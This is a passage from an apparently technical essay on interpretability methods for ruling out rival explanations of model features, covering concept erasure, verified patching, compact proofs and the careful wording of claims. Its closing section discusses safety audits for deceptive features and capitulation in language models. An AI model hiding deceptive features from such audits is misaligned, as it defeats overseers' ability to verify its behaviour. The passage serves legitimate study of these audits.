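Measurement error can make even the floor too high. Suppose 1,000 candidates have no effect, and each measurement is off by about 0.1 because it uses a limited number of inputs. The candidate with the largest measured effect will then appear to have an effect of about 0.3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that such false findings become more likely as the class grows. The analyst can check for this by measuring that candidate again on inputs the search didn't use.

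### Three hundred random candidates

When a class is too large to test in full, an analyst can test a random sample. Suppose 300 randomly chosen candidates all have smaller effects than the reported feature. If a share p of the class were stronger, the chance of missing every stronger candidate would be

(1 − p)^300.

This falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the analyst can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the class is stronger.

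Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionary for Llama-3.1-8b has 32,768 entries, so 1% of it is more than 300 entries. To have a 95% chance of finding a single stronger entry, an analyst would have to test 95% of the dictionary, or about 31,130 entries. It then makes sense to test them all, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did.

Sampling works even less well for directions. An internal state in Llama-3.1-8b has 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. The chance that the cosine reaches 0.1 is less than one in a billion. By the formula used earlier for GPT-2 small, fewer than one direction in 10^598 has a cosine of 0.7 or more with the fixed direction.

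Suppose that |g| is again 5 and the reported direction has an effect of 1. A random direction typically has an effect of 5/64, or about 0.08, so the reported direction will almost certainly beat all 300 random ones. But another direction has an effect of 5. An analyst could infer this from the sample, because multiplying the typical effect by 64 gives |g|. An analyst who looked only at the ranking would wrongly conclude that no direction has a larger effect than the reported one.

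Random directions remain useful as a control for whether removing anything at all would do as much damage.

### Erasing one concept

If the analyst can label a concept in the data, one experiment can cover many directions that encode it. *Concept erasure* edits internal states so that a certain kind of classifier can no longer recover the concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it on BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's states, then removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this on what remained until no new classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they checked how well BERT still predicted words.

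A classifier reading BERT's activations at one point in the network could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT evidently relies on parts of speech at that point, but not on phrase beginnings.

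That null result comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applies the same procedure to number, the concept in the manager example, and argues that removing an encoding the model uses should make it worse at agreement.

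Repeated removal tends to take out much more than the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for 41 kinds of grammatical relation between words. Repeated removal lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 5%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT needs these relations. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes less, lowered accuracy to 87%, while accuracy under its random control stayed at 94%. Removing too much undermines only positive results, because if the output survives an overly broad removal, the experiment rules out more than the analyst intended.

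*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every label. For a concept with two labels and average states m₀ and m₁, the edit amounts to

new state = h − t(h) (m₁ − m₀),

where t(h) is a linear score whose average is exactly 1 higher for one label than for the other. Subtracting it makes the two averages equal. Many scores would do this, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the states least on average. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, the edit removes at most one direction for a two-label concept, once the states have been rescaled to have equal variance in all directions.

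Suppose an analyst of the manager example labels whether each noun names an animal, erases that concept with LEACE, and finds that the verbs don't change. On those inputs, the model can produce the same verbs without any information about animals that a linear predictor could have read at that location. This result covers every linear encoding of the concept, including ones nobody has found, but each other concept needs its own labels. The verbs could also stay the same because a backup compensates for the loss, or because two encodings with opposite effects cancel.

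The guarantee covers only linear readers, so a nonlinear one may still recover the feature. Suppose that after erasure, plural subjects always have the value 0 along some direction, while singular subjects have −1 three times out of four and +3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so number counts as erased, but a later layer that separates zero from non-zero values can recover it perfectly. Even for linear readers, the guarantee concerns only average prediction error under a broad family of penalties. In this example, a randomly chosen singular subject still has a lower value than a randomly chosen plural one 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that equal averages don't make every linear score useless for ranking.

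*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions that guarantee no reader of any kind can recover a concept from an encoded state. An encoder turns each state into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the state from the code and the concept's label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, the code contains no information about the concept and keeps everything else in the state. An analyst could turn this into an intervention by decoding every input's code with the same label.

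But the proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the state, and it doesn't show that training reaches the required conditions. Simai and colleagues therefore test their results with non-linear probes, but a probe's failure to find the concept doesn't prove that the concept is gone. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every non-linear probe without damaging the state is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

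Erasure can at least cover more than one location. *LEACE* also removes parts of speech at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to states already changed by the earlier ones. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. Predicting from token frequencies alone would give 2.90. If the error had stayed at 0.69 after parts of speech were removed, the result would have ruled out a need for linear encodings of them at any of the edited layers.

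### Every value of the remainder

Erasure needs a label for each concept. An alternative that needs no labels is to vary everything outside the reported circuit. The four-run design does this with one value from one other input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) covers every value that any input in a continuous region can produce. The method joins two copies of an image classifier. One copy runs the circuit on the input of interest, and the other runs on an arbitrary input from the region to supply the values outside the circuit. A verifier then tries to prove that the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

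If the proof succeeds, it puts a ceiling on the combined effect of the remainder, but a rival may still exist inside it. One of their toy networks, which they use to define different kinds of minimal circuit, has this problem. The network computes six bits from two inputs,

x₁, x₁, x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0,

and combines them with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of bits are 1. The result always equals x₂.

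A circuit consisting of the third bit alone passes the test, because the other five bits cancel when they take their values from any other input. A second circuit, which shares no parts with the first, also passes. It consists of one copy of x₁ and one copy of x₁ ⊕ x₂, which combine to x₂, and the other four bits cancel.

To exclude such rivals, the verifier would have to let the outside parts vary independently instead of taking them all from the same input. This makes the set of states much larger, so a tight upper bound is harder to prove.

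### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations of how a model works to prove that it is accurate. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The explanation of these models is simple. The attention head attends much more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to.

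Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy exactly, but this is slow and doesn't scale. A *compact proof* saves work by computing what the explained parts do and assuming the unexplained parts take the values that would hurt accuracy most. If the model would still be right, the contents of those parts don't matter, so the proof covers every feature in them without having to list them.

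One proof assumes the worst order for the four numbers and checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. This is enough because the mathematics of attention guarantees that a model that is right on all the related simpler inputs is also right on an input that mixes more numbers. Other proofs use more of the explanation and take fewer operations, but they guarantee less.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
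|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Bounds are often loose because they take the worst case for each part of a network separately. Suppose one part contributes y to the output and another contributes −y, where y lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases gives −2. The refinement in the last two rows addresses this by keeping track of some of what the two parts share.

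Gross and colleagues don't discuss rival features, but a compact proof can rule them out. In the second row, interventions on the parts that received worst-case values can lower accuracy by at most about 4.6 percentage points, provided they use values the proof covers. If ablating a reported feature lowered accuracy by 20 points, the proof would guarantee that this was more than anything confined to those parts could lower it, without assuming that effects add up.

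Worst-case errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices in a model and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, but such an estimate would no longer rule out an unusual rival.

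### Scaling the proofs up

Each of these proofs needed an explanation written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such an explanation from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose entries describe several layers at once. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error from the previous layer by the current layer's Lipschitz constant and adds any new error. For small models that write children's stories, this gives informative bounds for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

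Part of the new error comes from interactions between dictionary entries. On average, the strongest entry at a neuron accounts for only 30% of the total size of the entries' contributions there. A training penalty raises this share to 80% but also increases reconstruction error by 20%.

Ladner and Althoff's guarantees for GPT-2 also cover one layer at a time. For the dictionary at layer 1, their upper bound on the error in any one of the 768 coordinates is typically below 1. An error of 1 in every coordinate would add up to a vector of length √768, or about 28, and later layers could amplify it. The errors are larger at later layers. Retraining one dictionary with the verifier in mind lowered its error bound by about 90%.

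To extend the guarantee to the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that each layer's output states always fall within the region they verified for the next layer. At layer 6 that region is still about five times too small. They also warn that a dictionary can match the model closely and still lack an entry for an important feature.

An analyst working on a full-sized language model can therefore use only the first four methods in the table. Of these, only the gradient gives an upper bound for every direction at a location, but that bound applies to changes that may be too small to alter which verb the model predicts.

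| Method | Class it covers | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | Every direction at one location | A ceiling on the effect per unit of movement | Changes are small, and the inputs are those measured |
| DAS or another search | Any candidate the search could return, though it tests few of them | A floor: an effect at least this large exists | The final score comes from fresh inputs |
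| Random sample | The class from which the analyst draws | A ceiling on the share of stronger candidates, at a stated confidence | The draws are random, and a small share of rivals is tolerable |
| LEACE with an unchanged output | Everything a linear predictor could read about one labelled concept | The model doesn't need it at that location | The labels are right, and no backup or cancellation hides the loss |
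| Verified patching | All values that the remainder takes together over a region of inputs | A ceiling on their combined effect | The network is small enough to verify |
| Compact proof | Everything in the parts that receive worst-case values | A floor on accuracy, and so a ceiling on the harm those parts can do | The explanation is good enough to keep the worst case informative |

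## Stating a finding and its untested remainder

Analysts can easily claim more than their experiment supports. "We patched this direction and the verb changed" describes only what happened, but "We found the direction that controls the verb" also implies that no other direction does, and the experiment may contain no evidence for that.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The ladder has three rungs: which things occur together in the data, what happens when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next. The paper's main example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful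 request.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: the state at a layer predicts whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional: replacing that state changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
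| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

Ablation and patching, averaged over prompts, belong on the second rung. Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful patch shows only that changing the patched part is enough to shift the output, although researchers often describe it as finding the mechanism for a behaviour. To show that the part is the only one, the researcher must also rule out alternatives "within a defined mechanism class". This is close to the untested-feature problem, which also requires a declared class of candidates.

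The scheme's top level, counterfactual claims, fits neural networks imperfectly. An experimenter can run the same prompt through a network twice, once with a direction removed, and see exactly what would have happened, although Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further supervision. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed, because each choice gives a correct answer to a different counterfactual question. In Gong and colleagues' test of the name movers, for example, holding the backup heads fixed roughly tripled the measured effect.

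Moving up the ladder doesn't exclude rival explanations either. Suppose an analyst knows, for each of a thousand prompts, what flipping the direction v would have done to the verb. This is third-rung knowledge about v, but it doesn't cover a second direction, w. Joshi and colleagues allow for this by treating uniqueness as a separate problem, which they call an *identification gap*. A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Often several explanations fit equally well, and an honest report then includes all of them.

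They also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims. For each of 186 claims from 50 papers, they assigned one rung to the method and one to the wording. In roughly half of the cases, readers could take the wording to claim more than the method supports. Patching results described with "encodes" or "the circuit" were a common example. The result depends on how they assigned verbs to rungs, and they acknowledge that a verb like "encodes" may be a convention of the field. So the study is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

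### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this demonstration and proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, which can be wrong in four ways. In the manager example, these would be:

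1. Estimation error: the measured effect of −3.6 would have been different with other nouns.
2. Misfit: the network may store number in a form that no single direction describes well.
3. Non-identifiability: another explanation may account for the same results.
4. Mismatch: the experimenter measured the effect of a patch but reported what the model uses.

Better statistics can reduce the first problem but not the third, since a more precise estimate for v places no limit on w.

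To make the third problem precise, the paper has the researcher declare three things: the questions that the explanation should answer and how much each counts, the explanations the researcher will consider, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over the questions, of the error between the network's answer and the answer that e predicts.

Interchange intervention accuracy equals 1 − L(e) if the questions are swaps that all count equally and each prediction is either right or wrong. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest score.

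One explanation of the manager result is that the verb depends on v alone. Another is that the verb is plural if either v or w has its plural value. Both predict "are" when the experimenter patches v into "The manager". If that is the only patch tested, both have an error of zero, so the analyst should report both. Patching everything except v would distinguish them, because the first explanation predicts "is" and the second predicts "are".

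*Dead Salmons* recommends asking more questions when several causes in the network are each sufficient, and permitting fewer explanations when there are too many. Asking fewer questions never helps, because an explanation that answers every question correctly still does so after some are dropped. Permitting fewer explanations can leave a single one, but the restriction is then an assumption of the study rather than one of its findings.

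The proposal is limited as an answer to the untested-feature problem because the surviving explanations can include only those the analyst considered. A high error in the best of them suggests that the analyst missed something, but a low error doesn't show that the analyst considered every explanation.

*Dead Salmons* also recommends that researchers compare their result with results from randomised versions of the network, which takes little work. The chance that a trained network would outscore 20 randomised ones by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. Finally, the paper recommends that researchers explicitly list the alternatives their evidence leaves unresolved. It treats the formal notation as optional and exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

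### What studies of grammar concede

Several recent papers use DAS to find a single direction that controls a grammatical choice, so they closely resemble the manager example. The limitations they report show that current practice is far from naming an untested remainder.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) test sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" in several languages. They use distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction in one language, then check whether it also changes the verb in another. They acknowledge in their limitations section that DAS does not "reveal the complete mechanism the model uses". They give the example of Arabic, which has a dual form for two of something as well as a singular and a plural. An English direction might work poorly in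 Arabic for that reason, and the experiment could show the poor transfer without showing that the dual caused it.

This caveat covers parts the mechanism may have that the test sentences can't reveal, but not the possibility that another direction at the same token and layer might have as large an effect. The method returns one direction per location, so the results don't compare directions there.

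The other papers concern *filler-gap* sentences, in which a word at the front stands for something missing later. For example, "what" is the object of "saw" in "I know what she saw". Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, study why some of these sentences sound fine ("I know what he looked down and saw") and others odd ("I know what he hates art and loves"). They found a direction that makes models treat the odd sentences like the acceptable ones. In the body of the paper, they write that they can't observe which linguistic features the direction reflects, "nor rule out surface correlates such as transitivity" (whether a verb takes an object).

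This concession is the most useful one for a reader because it identifies a specific, testable alternative. The paper also gives evidence that the alternative is worth taking seriously, since a simple classifier given only the first verb, with no access to the language models, could tell the two kinds of sentence apart 75% of the time. But the concession appears in a passage about one experiment, not in the limitations section, and the introduction describes the mechanism as "necessary" for the effect. The experiment behind that description copied values from acceptable sentences into odd ones. It supports only sufficiency, because it didn't include the reverse swap or an ablation.

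Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied DAS to a small model trained on about as much text as a child encounters by the age of twelve. They note that a version of DAS that searches for subspaces with several dimensions "could have yielded stronger causal effects". This remark comes closest to acknowledging a rival feature, because a wider candidate class might contain one with a larger effect than the reported feature. They also mention that punctuation may have confounded the results, because a gap shows up as a prediction of a full stop or a question mark.

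*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025), an earlier paper that both later studies build on, lists different limitations. It covers only English, uses sentences generated from templates, and takes a contestable view of what counts as rule-like behaviour. It doesn't discuss other features that might explain the transfer between constructions. Its controls were subject-verb agreement and a contrast between transitive and intransitive verbs. Rozner and Shain object that this design measures whether a direction is sensitive to filler-gap sentences, not whether it is selective for them. They added control sentences that have no gap but otherwise differ from filler-gap sentences as little as possible. With their own method, which alters weights, changes spread to these controls about as much as to real filler-gap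 sentences for the first 1,000 steps of training, and less after that. A surface property shared by both kinds of sentence could therefore look like a filler-gap feature, at least early in training.

None of these four limitations sections addresses whether the model uses the direction in runs without an intervention. That omission matters more now that Sutter and colleagues have shown that even rotations can link unrelated directions.

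Other methods leave different things untested. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selects the individual units that respond most to agreement and acknowledges that this "may overlook more distributed syntactic representations". This accurately describes the candidate class and what lies outside it. Bal reports testing features one at a time and leaving their interactions untested. These limitations concern different parts of the remainder, so a study that states one may still need to state the other.

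### Whether exclusion is a fair demand

One could object that no science excludes every alternative, and that a feature is good enough if it lets people predict and control a model. Joshi and colleagues attribute a similar view to Neel Nanda and others, who argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring a practical goal closer, then judge methods by their performance on them. Measures such as how well a dictionary reconstructs a state would matter much less.

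Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real task. This requires evidence that rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail later. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that worked on familiar data but failed on unfamiliar data, edits to a model's factual knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question, and steering directions that became unreliable on new inputs.

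The reply is convincing about generalisation, but it doesn't show that uniqueness is necessary. If two directions both steer a model reliably on new prompts, an engineer can use either one and has no reason to care which has the larger effect. The engineer does need to rule out the possibility that the chosen direction will stop working. *Dead Salmons* takes a similar middle position, which it calls pragmatic. It holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but points out that a method judged only by usefulness can still produce findings as empty as the salmon's. It adds that non-identifiability is most serious for someone who believes a network implements one true algorithm, because the evidence would have to single that algorithm out.

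The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a more general reason to worry about unconsidered alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which works only if the truth is among the theories they considered. Stanford argues from history that it often isn't. Darwin, for instance, proposed that cells throughout the body send particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to offspring. On Stanford's account, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because the same inherited material shapes them both, although the evidence of the time supported that idea about as well as his own. If past scientists repeatedly missed such alternatives, present ones are probably missing them too.

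Interpretability has small-scale examples of the same thing, such as the apparent entailment variable that Geiger and colleagues traced to the identities of two words. But the analogy with Darwin is limited, because he couldn't inspect the material of inheritance, whereas an analyst can read and set every number in a network. A few of the available bounds, such as the ceiling that the gradient sets for small changes, also cover directions nobody has thought of. Stanford's argument is therefore weaker against a claim about all directions at one location than against a claim about concepts, because somebody has to think of a concept such as "transitivity" before anyone can test for it.

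An analyst who claims to have found *the* feature for grammatical number is also claiming to have ruled out other features, so a reader may ask for evidence that they were ruled out. It would be unreasonable to ask for that evidence from an analyst who reports only that a patch changes the verb.

### Steering a model and ruling out harm

Steering a model requires only one feature that works. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies capitulation, in which a model gives way under pressure. In one model, removing a single direction at every layer cut capitulation by about a quarter and left a related behaviour, abandonment, almost unchanged. The paper states the result in nearly those terms, specifying the direction, layers, model and measure, and reports no effect in a test on a second model. Someone who wants the first model to capitulate less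 can act on that result, and would benefit if a stronger direction also existed.

The same result gives almost no support to the claim that nothing else in the model causes capitulation. Three quarters of the behaviour remained, and the experiment doesn't show what produces it. Even if the behaviour had disappeared entirely, another feature might produce it on other prompts.

Editing, where an engineer wants to change one fact and leave the others alone, falls between these two cases. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Steering may require only knowing the subspace that contains a concept, even if one can't separate related concepts within it, while editing requires knowing the individual elements. They present this as a proposal and leave open how little identification would be enough in practice. An untested second copy of the fact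 would matter for editing, because the model could give the old answer again when someone phrases the question differently.

Safety claims are often the most demanding kind because they cover every feature. A single counterexample would refute the claim "No deceptive feature drives this model's answers." To support it, an analyst must first show that the tested features are related to deception. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined dictionary entries behind a model's true-or-false answers. Entries that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output changed the answers more than entries that mattered mainly to the probe. The paper warns that even the influential entries may not implement deception in general, since all the evidence comes from judging factual statements. The analyst must then rule out every other candidate, including groups of features and backup features.

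A failed ablation rules out less than it appears to. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports one well. It ablated one dictionary entry in one layer of GPT-2 small to explain why the model fails on certain sentences about giving, and the ablation didn't account for the failures. According to the paper, this "rules out the simplest causal story" and leaves open causes that involve several features, an earlier layer or a particular token. A developer who ablated one suspected deception feature and saw no change could conclude no more than this. If the available methods can't exclude the remaining causes, the developer should make a narrower claim, for example that the model behaved acceptably on a stated set of tests with that feature removed.

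### The manager sentence, rewritten

Suppose the analyst of "The manager" and "The managers" writes:

> We have identified the feature that controls subject-verb agreement in the model.

Nearly every phrase in "The feature controls subject-verb agreement in the model" overstates the finding. "The feature" implies exclusivity, the strongest of the five claims that one run may seem to support. "Controls" suggests that the model relies on the feature when it runs normally, but the analyst only patched it. "Subject-verb agreement" covers thousands of nouns and verbs, including sentences where other words separate them, but the run used only one noun and two verbs. "In the model" covers every layer and token, but the analyst intervened at only one layer and one token.

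With the invented numbers from that run, a version that claims only what the experiment showed would be:

> We patched a single direction at the noun, after one middle layer, from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager". The logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" fell from +3.0 to −0.6. Replacing the whole state at that location lowered it to −3.0. We did not patch any other direction there, alone or in combination, so others may have effects as large or larger. We also did not test whether the model depends on this direction when nobody intervenes.

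The first sentence gives the location, the candidate and the inputs, and the next two give the measure and the total effect. The last two describe the remainder specifically enough for another researcher to act on, unlike "further work is needed".

Each further experiment changes part of this statement. Suppose the direction is an entry in a dictionary of 16,384, and the analyst patches every entry singly on 500 pairs of nouns and finds that this one has the largest average effect. The fourth sentence could then become:

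> When we patched this dictionary's entries one at a time on 500 noun pairs, no other entry had as large an average effect. We did not test combinations of entries, directions outside the dictionary, or the dictionary's error term.
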